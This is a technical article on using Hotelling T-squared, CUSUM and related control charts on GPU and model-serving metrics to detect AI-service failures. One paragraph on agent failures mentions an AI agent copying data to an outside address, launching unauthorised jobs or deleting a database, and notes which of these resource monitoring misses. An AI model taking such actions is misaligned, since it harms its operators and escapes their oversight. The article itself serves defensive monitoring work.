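# Multivariate control charts on resource metrics for detecting AI-system failures in the cloud

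## Control charts, cloud telemetry and the ways AI systems fail

A control chart tracks a number computed repeatedly from a process and raises an alarm when that number crosses a limit set from a period of normal operation. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. A cloud data centre produces the same sort of data in far larger amounts, since every server that runs an AI model can report its processor load, memory use, power draw and response time. A multivariate control chart combines several of these readings into one number, so an unusual combination can set off the alarm even when each reading is normal on its own. How well this catches failures of AI systems depends on the statistics, and at least as much on whether a given failure changes the readings at all.

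### Ordinary variation, false alarms and delay

Readings vary even when a process is healthy. Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories, separated this ordinary variation from variation with an assignable cause, meaning a specific fault that someone could find and fix, such as a worn cutting tool or a dead server fan. The usual chart, described in *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* from the US standards agency NIST, has a centre line at the mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside those limits by chance, which is one false alarm in about 371 readings.

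A false-alarm rate of one in 371 is tolerable in a workshop that measures a few parts an hour, but servers report much faster. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the manual for the cluster-management toolkit Omnia, gives a default interval of ten seconds for GPU readings. At that rate, a single three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once an hour, and a thousand GPUs with one chart each would give about sixteen a minute. An operator on that scale has to widen the limits considerably, which slows detection.

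The average run length puts numbers on this trade. It is the expected number of readings before an alarm. With no fault present it should be long, because every alarm is then false; once a fault has begun it should be short, because it then measures the delay. NIST compares Shewhart's chart, which tests only the newest reading, with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over time:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart, average run length | CUSUM chart, average run length |
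|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 371 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 26.6 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With a reading every ten seconds, a shift of one standard deviation would go unnoticed for about seven minutes on the Shewhart chart and for under a minute and a half on the CUSUM. For big jumps the Shewhart chart is slightly quicker. (The comparison flatters the CUSUM a little. Its figures are for a chart that responds only to increases, and adding a second one for decreases would roughly halve the 336.)

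All of these figures are based on the true mean and standard deviation, which no operator knows. The operator instead estimates them from a reference period, which statisticians call Phase I. In this phase, the operator computes provisional limits, investigates the points outside them, removes those explained by a known fault, and recomputes the limits. In Phase II, the monitoring period, the operator compares new readings with the final limits. Shewhart wanted at least 25 samples of four readings each before trusting a chart.

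If the reference period was unusually quiet, the control limits will be too tight, and the chart will keep raising false alarms however well charts of its type perform on average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore distinguishes the run length of a single deployed chart from the average over all the reference samples that might have produced it. Estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases, so a good average offers little reassurance to the on-call engineer.

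It can be hard to find a reference period that stays valid for an AI service. *LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitoring system at Alibaba Cloud, lists frequent model switching and rapid software updates among the normal conditions of production. NIST advises recomputing control limits after a major change to the process, but it also advises against changing them often, because a chart compares current data with a fixed reference period. These two pieces of advice conflict when a service changes every week.

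In manufacturing, a process is "in control" if it is statistically predictable, even if its products are bad. Likewise, a chatbot that gave bad answers throughout the reference period, and still does, counts as in control.

### From telephone equipment to data centres

Shewhart sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924 and published a book on the method in 1931. That year the statistician Harold Hotelling published a test that extended the ordinary comparison of means to several correlated measurements at once. Its use in quality control grew out of Hotelling's work on testing bombsights during the Second World War.

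*A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (Hotelling, 1951) explains the problem with falling bombs. Each test bomb misses by some distance along the flight path and some distance to the side. The sideways errors are usually larger, so the normal misses form an ellipse around the target. An inspector who wants to accept 99% of normal bombs and reject everything beyond a boundary could use a circle or an ellipse that follows the scatter, but the ellipse has the smaller area. Abnormal bombs that are scattered widely are therefore less likely to land inside it, and the inspector catches more of them. Hotelling notes that this holds for a wide class of defects but not all. The shape of the ellipse had to come from an "initial period" of production, equivalent to the reference period, with bombs known to be defective removed. The distance measured relative to that shape later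 became the basis of Hotelling's T-squared chart.

E. S. Page of Cambridge introduced CUSUM in 1954 and proposed the average run length as a way to judge it. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, date the first multivariate CUSUM to 1988. They also describe an early application to computing, in which Lee and colleagues used control charts in 2012 to find anomalies in database performance and cut the manual work by 90%.

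In *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017) tested the three-sigma rule, the simplest form of control chart, on production data at Twitter. The rule caught large spikes but missed values that were unusual only for their time of day. Splitting the series into windows did not fix this, and the data were rarely normally distributed. The tests covered one metric at a time on a social network's servers, so they are only indirect evidence about T-squared charts on AI telemetry, though nothing suggests that data from AI services are less seasonal or closer to normal.

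### What an operator can measure on an AI service

The readings come from two sources. The chip maker's monitoring software reads counters on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documents these counters for NVIDIA GPUs. The program that serves the model also measures requests. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists these measurements for vLLM, an open-source server for language models.

| Metric | What it measures |
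|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any program was running on the GPU |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time in which the GPU's processing units had work assigned, including work waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits were active |
| GPU memory in use | How full the memory is |
| Memory bandwidth use | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from GPU memory |
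| Power, temperature, clock frequency | Physical state of the chip |
| PCIe and NVLink traffic | Bytes per second over the PCIe bus (to the host computer, for example) and over NVLink, the fast link between GPUs |
| Queue length | Requests waiting for a place |
| Time to first token | Delay before the answer begins |
| Time per output token | Pace of the answer once it has begun |
| Key-value cache use | How full the model's working memory for current requests is |

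Several of vLLM's metrics are running totals or histograms, which the operator has to convert into rates or percentiles before charting them. Some GPUs cannot count certain metrics at the same time, so NVIDIA's software switches between them and estimates each from samples. It then returns zeros if polled too often. When an engineer pauses collection to run a debugging tool, the readings come back blank. A multivariate chart needs all its metrics from the same moment, and unfiltered zeros would trigger false alarms caused by the monitoring system.

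Understanding the last three rows of the table requires knowing how a language model handles a request. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt and saves intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in GPU memory. In the decode phase, it writes the answer one token at a time, each time reading back the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Time to first token therefore reflects prefill plus any wait in the queue, while time per output token reflects decode.

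Prefill and decode can both slow down when nothing is faulty. Du and colleagues model the load of a decode step as the number of simultaneous requests multiplied by their length so far, because reading the saved keys and values is most of the work. More users or longer conversations therefore slow token generation even on healthy hardware. Prefill time is harder to predict, and in production it varied widely even for prompts of equal length, because the server can skip any part of a prompt that is already in its cache. For that reason, Du and colleagues mostly leave prefill out of their anomaly detection.

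GPU utilisation is the most familiar metric in the table but one of the least informative. It measures the time during which some program was running, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* notes that it can stay high during overhead and synchronisation. A GPU waiting for another that has stalled can therefore appear fully busy. Multiprocessor activity is a finer measure, but it also counts work that is only waiting for memory as active. NVIDIA considers a value of 0.8 or more necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU.

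Combining metrics could help here. In a demonstration published by NVIDIA, an artificial load runs on an A100 GPU, and overall engine activity and tensor activity rise together, from zero when idle to about 0.97 and 0.93 under load. A reading of 0.97 for the engine and zero for the tensor circuits would be within each metric's normal range, but the pair would be unlike anything in the record, like a bomb that lands inside the circle but outside the ellipse. Real services mix many kinds of work, so the two metrics will be less closely correlated than in the demonstration.

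### Four classes of failure

Crashes and errors show up most clearly in resource metrics. When a serving process dies, it releases its GPU memory, power falls towards the idle level, and the queues on other servers grow as they take over the traffic. A chart would detect all this, but so would a simpler script that checks every few seconds whether the server is alive. A dead machine may also stop sending metrics, which leaves the chart with no data to test. A chart is more useful before the crash, for instance when memory use rises slowly for hours until none is left, because a CUSUM is designed to detect small, persistent rises. Errors that leave the server running vary more in their effects. GPU activity drops while incoming traffic holds steady if the server rejects requests on arrival, but the resource metrics hardly change if only one request in ten thousand fails.

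A fail-slow fault slows a system without stopping it. For example, an overheated chip lowers its clock frequency, so each decode step takes longer, time per output token rises and eventually the queue grows. Du and colleagues reproduce such faults by locking GPU clocks at their minimum, saturating the links between GPUs, and forcing GPU-to-GPU transfers to detour through the host's memory. Because a heavier workload also slows tokens, their system first predicts how long a step should take and then charts the excess over the prediction. Averaging over requests can also hide a fault from a chart. One request involves hundreds of decode steps, so a mid-request stall of a second or two can vanish from the average even though the user notices it.

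Silent quality failures worsen the model's answers while the service still appears healthy. Most of them do not affect resource metrics. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Generating that sentence took the same computation as generating a correct one of equal length. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classes a little over half of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, and calls a failure structurally invisible when no function of the available signals can separate it from normal operation. If the readings have the same distribution with the fault as without it, a control chart's average run length is the same after the fault as before it, and any alarm is a coincidence. A neural network given the same readings could not detect the fault either.

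Some failures that produce bad answers are exceptions because they also change resource use. A model stuck repeating itself generates text until it reaches its length limit, which lengthens decode and fills the key-value cache. Mistakenly deploying a smaller model than intended would probably reduce memory use and make responses unusually fast. Numerical corruption is harder to detect from resource metrics, because arithmetic on invalid numbers takes as long as arithmetic on valid ones. vLLM has a separate counter for requests whose output scores contain invalid numbers, which can reveal corruption that doesn't affect GPU utilisation.

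The last class is unwanted actions by an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands, calling other software or sending messages. Whether such an action noticeably changes the metrics depends on what the agent does. Copying a large dataset to an outside address raises network traffic, and launching unauthorised computing jobs raises processor use. Deleting a database or sending a confidential email takes one short command, whose resource use is hard to distinguish from that of thousands of legitimate commands. Even when an action is visible, a chart can show only that the agent's resource use was unusual, not whether anybody wanted the result.

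### Detection and the baseline method

A chart can detect a failure if its alarm arrives in time to be useful and its false alarms are few enough for operators to tolerate. Whether it can will differ across the four classes. Whether a chart is a fair baseline for judging other detectors is a separate question. A report that an elaborate detector beat a control chart means little unless both had the same metrics, reference period and allowance of false alarms, and the chart had the basic preparation that a competent practitioner would give it.

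After the three-sigma rule failed at Twitter, Hochenbaum and colleagues subtracted the trend and the daily pattern from the data, replaced the mean and standard deviation with measures less affected by outliers, and went back to a fairly simple test for extreme values. A neural network that beat the three-sigma rule on the raw data might have learned little beyond the time of day. The Alibaba system is also elaborate mainly in how it predicts normal latency. Its alarm is a three-sigma limit on a moving average of the prediction error, which is a single variable, and it does not use T-squared.

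A control chart that misses faults can still be useful as a baseline, because if a more elaborate detector misses the same faults, its added complexity has not improved detection. When every fault in a recording is very large, the chart may catch them all, in which case the recording is too easy to use for ranking detectors.

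## How T-squared and CUSUM charts turn many metrics into one alarm

Hotelling's T-squared extends the three-sigma chart to several metrics at once and accounts for how they normally move together. Like the three-sigma chart, it uses only the newest reading, so operators detect small, persistent shifts with multivariate versions of CUSUM and the moving average.

### Distance from normal, corrected for correlation

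For a single metric, let x be the new reading, x̄ the mean over the reference period and s the standard deviation. The standardised reading is z = (x − x̄)/s, and a three-sigma chart raises an alarm when z² is above 9. In terms of the variance s², z² is (x − x̄)(s²)⁻¹(x − x̄).

With p metrics, x and x̄ become columns of p numbers, and a p-by-p covariance matrix S replaces the variance. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each metric, and the other entries hold the covariance of each pair. The same expression then gives Hotelling's statistic for a single reading:

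T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

The ᵀ turns the column of deviations into a row, so that the product is one number.

The inverse of S makes T² an ordinary squared distance with scale and correlation removed. S can be factored as AAᵀ for some matrix A, and multiplying the deviations by A⁻¹ gives p new variables, y = A⁻¹(x − x̄), which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. For such variables, ordinary squared distance, yᵀy, is a sensible measure of how unusual a reading is, and it equals (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄). T² also doesn't depend on units, so memory in bytes and memory in gigabytes give the same result.

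T² is also the largest squared z-score that any weighted sum of the metrics can produce. A T² alarm therefore means that some combination of metrics is far outside its usual range, even if no single metric is.

### A busy GPU that generates few tokens

Suppose that on some server GPU utilisation and token throughput (tokens generated per second) have a correlation of 0.9, because a busier GPU usually generates more tokens. The 0.9 is invented for the example. With both metrics standardised, the formula becomes

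T² = (z₁² − 1.8 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.19

At a false-alarm rate of 0.0027, the same as for a three-sigma chart, the limit for two metrics is 11.83.

| Utilisation (z₁) | Throughput (z₂) | T² | T² alarm? | Three-sigma alarm on either metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.4 | No | No |
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 45 | Yes | No |
| +3.2 | +3.2 | 10.8 | No | Yes, on both |

In the second row, GPU use is higher than usual and throughput is lower, which could happen if the GPU is waiting for a stalled neighbour. Each value is unremarkable on its own, but the difference between the two metrics normally has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. A difference of 3 is therefore 6.7 standard deviations, and 6.7 squared is about 45.

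The third row shows a weakness of T². Because the two metrics usually rise together, a joint rise has to be larger to trigger the T² chart than to trigger either separate chart. Both a surge in traffic and a bug that sends every request twice would cause such a rise. Replacing separate charts with T² therefore makes it easier to detect changes in how the metrics relate to each other, but slightly harder to detect faults that resemble heavy load.

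*Multivariate Control Charts*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, gives an example unrelated to computing. It charts 20 samples of two measurements whose correlation is about 0.92. The T² chart puts samples 10 and 20 outside the limit, while separate charts of the two measurements raise no alarm.

### Where to set the limit

If the operator knew the true mean and covariance, and the readings were normal and independent, T² would be the sum of p squared standard normal variables. That sum has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. For a false-alarm rate α, the limit is the point that the distribution exceeds with probability α:

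limit = χ²(p; 1 − α)

At α = 0.0027 the limit is 9 for one metric, 11.83 for two and 26.9 for ten.

In practice the operator estimates the mean and covariance from m readings in the reference period. Errors in those estimates make T² more variable, so the limit has to be higher. For a new reading, Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, give

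limit = [p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p))] × F(p, m − p; 1 − α)

where F is the matching point of the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. For two metrics at α = 0.0027, this gives a limit of 16.8 with 25 reference readings, 12.8 with 100 and 11.9 with 1,000. The formula needs m to be larger than p, because otherwise S has no inverse.

Checking the reference period for faults requires another limit. Each reference reading helped to determine the mean and covariance, so an extreme one pulls the estimates towards itself and lowers its own T². With m reference readings, T² can never exceed (m − 1)²/m. For ten readings that maximum is 8.1, so none of them could ever trigger an alarm at a limit of 11.83. The correct limit is (m − 1)²/m times an upper percentile of the beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (m − p − 1)/2, where p is the number of metrics.

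The limit for new data can be much higher than the limit for reference data. *Multivariate Control Charts* tracks five impurities in batches of a drug. The limit for the 30 reference batches is 12.1. The analyst then drops two unusual batches and uses the remaining 28 to set a limit of 22.4 for new batches. Using the first limit for new batches would cause many false alarms.

### Adding up small deviations

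A small, persistent shift may take a long time to push any one reading over the limit. Some operators add rules to a T² chart, such as an alarm when two of three consecutive points are fairly high. According to Bersimis and colleagues, a set of such rules cuts the delay for moderate shifts by about 25%. A CUSUM chart cuts the delay considerably more.

For a single standardised metric, a CUSUM chart has one running sum for increases and another for decreases:

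C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the alarm goes off when either exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k at each step keeps ordinary noise from building up. The operator usually sets k to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations, and then chooses h to give an acceptable average run length when the process is in control.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives an example with 15 simulated readings and a standard deviation of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven readings and about 56.5 after that, but all 15 stay inside the three-sigma limits. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper CUSUM rises from 0.14 at the seventh reading to 5.91 at the twelfth, where it exceeds h and triggers the alarm on the fifth reading after the shift.

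The last time the sum was zero also estimates when the change began. In this example, the sum was last zero after the first reading, so the estimate is six readings too early. For an engineer looking for the software update that caused a fault, the estimate is a rough guide.

The earlier comparison from NIST used a CUSUM for increases only. The textbook's figures include both sums:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Same CUSUM with a head start |
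|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also gives fewer false alarms. With the head start in the last column, both sums start at h/2 instead of zero. This is useful just after an engineer restarts a server, when there is a fair chance that the fault is still there. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster than the ordinary CUSUM for large shifts, so operators often run the two together.

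Machine-learning engineers may know the CUSUM as the Page-Hinkley test, a common detector of drift in data. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the two formulas are mathematically equivalent. But quality engineers take the mean from a target or a reference period, while users of Page-Hinkley mostly take the average of all readings so far. A slowly developing fault can shift that average, which partly masks the fault. A comparison that includes Page-Hinkley has therefore tested a kind of CUSUM, but perhaps one that is worse at detecting slow faults.

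### The sense in which CUSUM is optimal

Papers often call CUSUM optimal, which is true under specific conditions. The general version of the chart uses likelihoods. Let f₀ be the probability density of readings before the fault and f₁ the density afterwards, and let ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). This is positive when a reading is more likely under the fault than without it. The chart is

Wᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ₋₁ + ℓ(xᵢ))

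The average of ℓ is negative before the fault and positive after it, so W stays near zero and then climbs. For a normally distributed metric whose mean shifts up by δ standard deviations, ℓ equals δ(z − δ/2). Substituting this gives the earlier recursion for increases with every term multiplied by δ, which is why k should be half the shift.

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) notes that no chart can minimise the average delay for every possible starting time of the fault. A definition of "best" must therefore specify which delay counts. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first minimax definition, in 1971. He considered only charts whose in-control average run length is at least some chosen value, and defined the best as the one with the smallest expected delay in the worst case, where the fault begins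 at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable sequence of earlier readings.

Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the exact result holds at any permitted false-alarm rate but needs a slight modification of the recursion above.

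The proofs assume independent readings and exact knowledge of both f₀ and f₁. An operator can estimate f₀ from a reference period, but rarely knows how large the next fault will be. Lorden's worst case is also pessimistic. A later criterion from Moshe Pollak averages over the earlier readings and takes the worst case only over the time the change starts. Under Pollak's criterion, CUSUM is optimal only in the limit of rare false alarms. The Shewhart chart is optimal in another sense, since it has the highest probability, for a given false-alarm rate, of an alarm on the first reading after the change.

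The theory also shows how much delay a lower false-alarm rate costs. When false alarms are rare, the CUSUM's delay is approximately

delay ≈ log(average run length in control) / D

where D is the average of ℓ after the fault, equal to δ²/2 for a normal shift. If δ is 1, cutting false alarms to a tenth adds only about 4.6 readings to the delay. Doing the same on a Shewhart chart means moving the limits from 3 to about 3.64 standard deviations, which lengthens the average delay from 44 readings to about 240.

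### Accumulating several metrics at once

It is tempting to combine the two ideas by running a CUSUM on the value of T². Bersimis and colleagues report that Crosier, and also Pignatiello and Runger, tried versions of this and found poor run lengths. T² is never negative, so noise in opposite directions adds up when it should cancel. It works better to accumulate the deviations first, as vectors, and then measure the distance. (A CUSUM of T² does have a use. J. D. Healy derived it for a fault that makes all the metrics more erratic without moving their averages.)

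When the operator knows how a fault will shift the metrics, they can monitor a single variable. Healy's other chart, published in 1987, projects each reading onto the direction of the expected shift and runs an ordinary CUSUM on the result. Woodall and Ncube had already proposed a multivariate CUSUM in 1985. Their scheme runs a separate CUSUM on each metric and raises an alarm when any of them does. Chang and Ghafariasl incorrectly date the first multivariate CUSUM to 1988.

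In the GPU example, suppose that a fault lowers throughput by one standard deviation and leaves utilisation unchanged. With a correlation of 0.9, the shift has a Mahalanobis distance of 1/√0.19, or about 2.3. The average delays, calculated for independent normal readings, are roughly:

| Chart | Readings until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart of throughput | 44 |
| CUSUM of throughput | 10 |
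| T² of throughput and utilisation | 6 |
| Healy's CUSUM of both, aimed at this fault | 2 to 3 |

Healy's chart here in effect predicts throughput from utilisation and accumulates the shortfall. The Alibaba system similarly predicts the time of a decode step and charts the excess. Adding utilisation helps only because it is so strongly correlated with throughput. At a correlation of 0.5 the distance would be 1.15, hardly better than watching throughput alone. A chart designed to detect one fault can also miss another that moves the metrics in a different direction.

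Crosier's multivariate CUSUM does not require a known direction. It keeps a running vector u, which starts at zero. For each new reading, the chart adds the deviation, measures the length of the result, and shrinks it by k:

dᵢ = √[(uᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (uᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − x̄)]

uᵢ = 0 if dᵢ ≤ k; otherwise uᵢ = (uᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − x̄)(1 − k/dᵢ)

The alarm goes off when the length of uᵢ, which equals max(0, dᵢ − k), exceeds h. Crosier recommended setting k to half the Mahalanobis distance of the shift the chart is meant to detect. The operator finds h by simulation.

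If every reading in the GPU example is (+0.5, −0.5), each has a T² of 5, so the T² chart never raises an alarm. With k = 0.5, the length of u grows by about 1.7 at every reading and soon passes any reasonable limit. If the readings alternate between (+0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, +0.5), every second reading cancels the one before it and u returns to zero.

The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average, or MEWMA, replaces the sum with an average that gives older readings less and less weight:

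wᵢ = r(xᵢ − x̄) + (1 − r)wᵢ₋₁

T²ᵢ = wᵢᵀ S_w⁻¹ wᵢ, where S_w = [r/(2 − r)]S

A smaller r makes the chart average over more past readings, and r = 1 makes it an ordinary T² chart. The expression for S_w is accurate once the chart has been running for a while; an exact version gives smaller values at the start, so the chart responds faster then. For r = 0.1 and an in-control average run length of about 200, *Multivariate Control Charts* lists simulated limits of 8.66 for two metrics, 14.56 for five and 22.67 for ten. In the chapter's demonstration, the means of four metrics shift by a combined distance of 1.02 after the tenth reading, and the MEWMA signals on the seventeenth.

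In the comparisons that Bersimis and colleagues review, the MEWMA does at least as well as Crosier's chart, so either is a reasonable baseline. The MEWMA has a drawback called inertia. If its moving average has drifted one way by chance when a fault pushes it the other way, the fault has to undo that drift before the chart can raise an alarm. Running a T² chart alongside the MEWMA reduces this problem.

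All of these charts need a value for every metric before they can update. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, describe the delay this causes when one component arrives later than the other. Their chart updates as each value arrives, but it handles only pairs of event times, such as the failure times of two parts. If GPU counters arrive every few seconds and latency percentiles every minute, an operator using T² has to wait for the latency percentiles or fill in their last known values.

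### Principal components and what they leave out

A server's GPU power, multiprocessor activity and tensor activity tend to rise and fall together. With 20 or 30 such metrics, some weighted sums of them barely vary. T² divides by the variance of those sums, so when the variance is close to zero, a tiny measurement error can make T² very large.

Principal component analysis is the usual remedy. It replaces the p metrics with p uncorrelated weighted sums, called components, in order of decreasing variance. The weights of component j are an eigenvector of S, and its variance lⱼ is the matching eigenvalue. If tⱼ is the component's value for a new reading, then the sum of tⱼ²/lⱼ over all p components is exactly the old T². The operator keeps the first k components (this k has nothing to do with the CUSUM's), which account for most of the variance, and calculates two statistics:

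T²ₖ = t₁²/l₁ + … + tₖ²/lₖ

Q = tₖ₊₁² + … + tₚ²

T²ₖ is large when a reading is extreme in a familiar way, such as very heavy load. Q is the squared distance between the reading and its reconstruction from the k components, so it is large when the metrics depart from their usual relationships. Because Q doesn't divide by the small variances, it avoids the problem with near-duplicate metrics.

The limit for T²ₖ comes from the earlier F formula, with k in place of p. The limit for Q is an approximation:

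limit = θ₁ × [c√(2θ₂g²)/θ₁ + θ₂g(g − 1)/θ₁² + 1]^(1/g)

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the discarded eigenvalues, their squares and their cubes, respectively; g = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²); and c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Because either chart can raise a false alarm, each should get about half of the total allowed false-alarm rate.

In the GPU example, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two standardised metrics and has 95% of the variance. The second is proportional to their difference. If an operator keeps only the first, the faulty reading, (+1.5, −1.5), has a T²ₖ of zero, the most normal value possible. Its Q is 4.5, against a limit of about 0.9 at α = 0.0027, because the entire fault is in the residual. A study that tests a principal-component T² without Q omits the statistic that would catch a busy GPU generating few tokens.

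Principal components depend on the units of the metrics, whereas the full T² does not. A memory reading in bytes would have a very large variance and dominate the first component, so the operator should standardise the metrics before computing the components.

### Finding the metrics behind an alarm

An on-call engineer who gets a T² alarm needs to know where to look. The statistician J. Edward Jackson listed four requirements for any multivariate procedure. It should show whether the process is in control, have a specified overall false-alarm probability, account for the relationships between variables, and help identify the problem when the process is out of control. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, regard identifying the problem as the hardest of the four.

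A simple method is to recalculate T² with each metric left out in turn and measure the drop. The drop equals the squared error, in standard deviations, of predicting that metric from all the others. In the GPU example, T² is 45. Removing throughput leaves only utilisation's 1.5² = 2.25, a drop of 42.75. Removing utilisation gives the same drop. The method correctly identifies the pair as the problem, but neither it nor any other calculation on this one reading can show which of the two metrics has gone wrong.

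A fuller method, from Mason and colleagues, splits T² into p parts that add up to the total. The first part is the squared z of one metric, the second is the squared error of predicting another metric from the first, and so on. The split depends on the order of the metrics. If utilisation is 3 standard deviations high and throughput is exactly average, T² is 47.4. Starting with utilisation assigns 9 to utilisation and 38.4 to throughput, whereas starting with throughput assigns all 47.4 to utilisation. Ten metrics have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but Mason and colleagues also devised a scheme that avoids computing most of them.

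With principal components, the engineer can find the component with the most extreme value and plot how much each metric contributes to it. These contribution plots work well for large sets of overlapping metrics.

In a worked example from a chemical plant, Bersimis and colleagues estimate a T² chart of three variables from 100 readings, and the 101st sets off an alarm. Two graphical methods both point to the third variable. Their agreement is encouraging, but the example doesn't include what had gone wrong, so it can't confirm that the methods were right. Even when such methods pick out the right metric, they don't identify the cause. Throughput that is low for the level of utilisation might come from a failing network link or an overheated chip, or merely from users sending longer prompts.

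### A thousand charts

A false-alarm rate of 0.0027 is far too high for a large fleet. With a reading every 15 seconds, a thousand independent charts make 5.76 million tests a day, and 0.27% of those is about 15,550 false alarms. At any given reading, there is a 93% chance that at least one chart gives a false alarm. If the charts are correlated, as they will be when many GPUs work on the same job, the expected total stays the same but the alarms come in bursts.

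T² reduces false alarms by reducing the number of charts. Ten separate charts on each of a thousand GPUs would give about 155,500 false alarms a day, while one T² chart per GPU would give 15,550. To get down to one a day across the fleet, the operator also has to raise the limit, from 11.83 to 31.1 for two metrics. The busy GPU with low throughput has a T² of 45, so it would still set off the alarm.

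Higher limits make small shifts much slower to detect. For a thousand single-metric Shewhart charts to raise only one false alarm a day in total, their limits have to be about 5.2 standard deviations from the mean. A chart would then take about 84,000 readings, or two weeks, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. For a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate, the delay formula gives about 31 readings, or eight minutes. Both figures assume that readings are independent and remain normally distributed more than five standard deviations from the mean. Server telemetry rarely meets either assumption, even approximately, because it is autocorrelated and has heavy tails.

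## Non-Gaussian metrics, many metrics and short reference periods

An operator can compute T² for any data as long as the covariance matrix S has an inverse. With the true mean and covariance, the average T² over healthy readings is exactly p, the number of metrics, whatever the distribution. But the chi-squared, F and beta formulas for the control limits assume normally distributed (Gaussian) readings, as do the standard run lengths for CUSUM charts.

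Without the Gaussian assumption, the guaranteed bound on false alarms is weak. T² is never negative and averages p over healthy readings, so at most a fraction p/c of them can exceed a limit c. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.0027 for every possible distribution, the limit for two metrics would have to be about 740 instead of 11.83. A limit that high would miss the busy GPU with low throughput, whose T² was 45.

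### Heavy tails

Student's t distribution is a common model for metrics that look roughly normal most of the time but produce extreme values more often. The fewer its degrees of freedom, the heavier its tails. Suppose two metrics jointly follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and have the same mean and covariance as in the normal model. Even a very long reference period would then give the operator the same S. The chance that a healthy reading exceeds a limit c is

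normal: P(T² > c) = e^(−c/2)

Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom: P(T² > c) = (1 + c/3)^(−5/2)

The second formula comes from the F distribution with 2 and 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled because the covariance of this t distribution is 5/3 of its scale matrix. At the limit of 11.83, it gives a false-alarm probability of 4.94^(−2.5), or about 0.018, per reading. The average run length therefore falls from 370 readings to about 54. With a reading every ten seconds, false alarms come every nine minutes on average instead of every hour.

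The error grows as the operator raises the limit:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Normal-theory limit, two metrics | Actual rate with Student-t data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.99 | 6.4% |
| 1% | 9.21 | 3.0% |
| 0.27% | 11.83 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 5.76 million | 31.1 | 0.23% |

The limit in the last row gave a fleet of a thousand GPUs one false alarm a day. With Student-t data, it would give about 13,000 false alarms a day. A limit of 29 restores a false-alarm rate of 0.27% on a single chart, and the busy GPU still exceeds it. Restoring one false alarm a day across the fleet requires a limit of about 1,515, which puts the busy GPU far below the limit.

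### Skewed, bounded and intermittent metrics

Server metrics can also depart from the normal distribution in ways that a t distribution doesn't describe. The numbers in the next four examples are invented.

Latency usually has a long upper tail. If its logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 1.5% of healthy readings are more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.135% for a normal metric. The lower limit, three standard deviations below the mean, is negative, so a chart of this metric cannot detect unusually fast responses, which might occur after someone deploys a smaller model by mistake.

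Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so if it averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, no reading can reach the upper three-sigma limit of 105%.

Error counts are mostly zero. If a server averages one error per hundred readings, the standard deviation of its error count is about 0.1, so a single error is 9.9 standard deviations above the mean and always triggers an alarm. If the reference period contains no errors, the variance is zero and S has no inverse.

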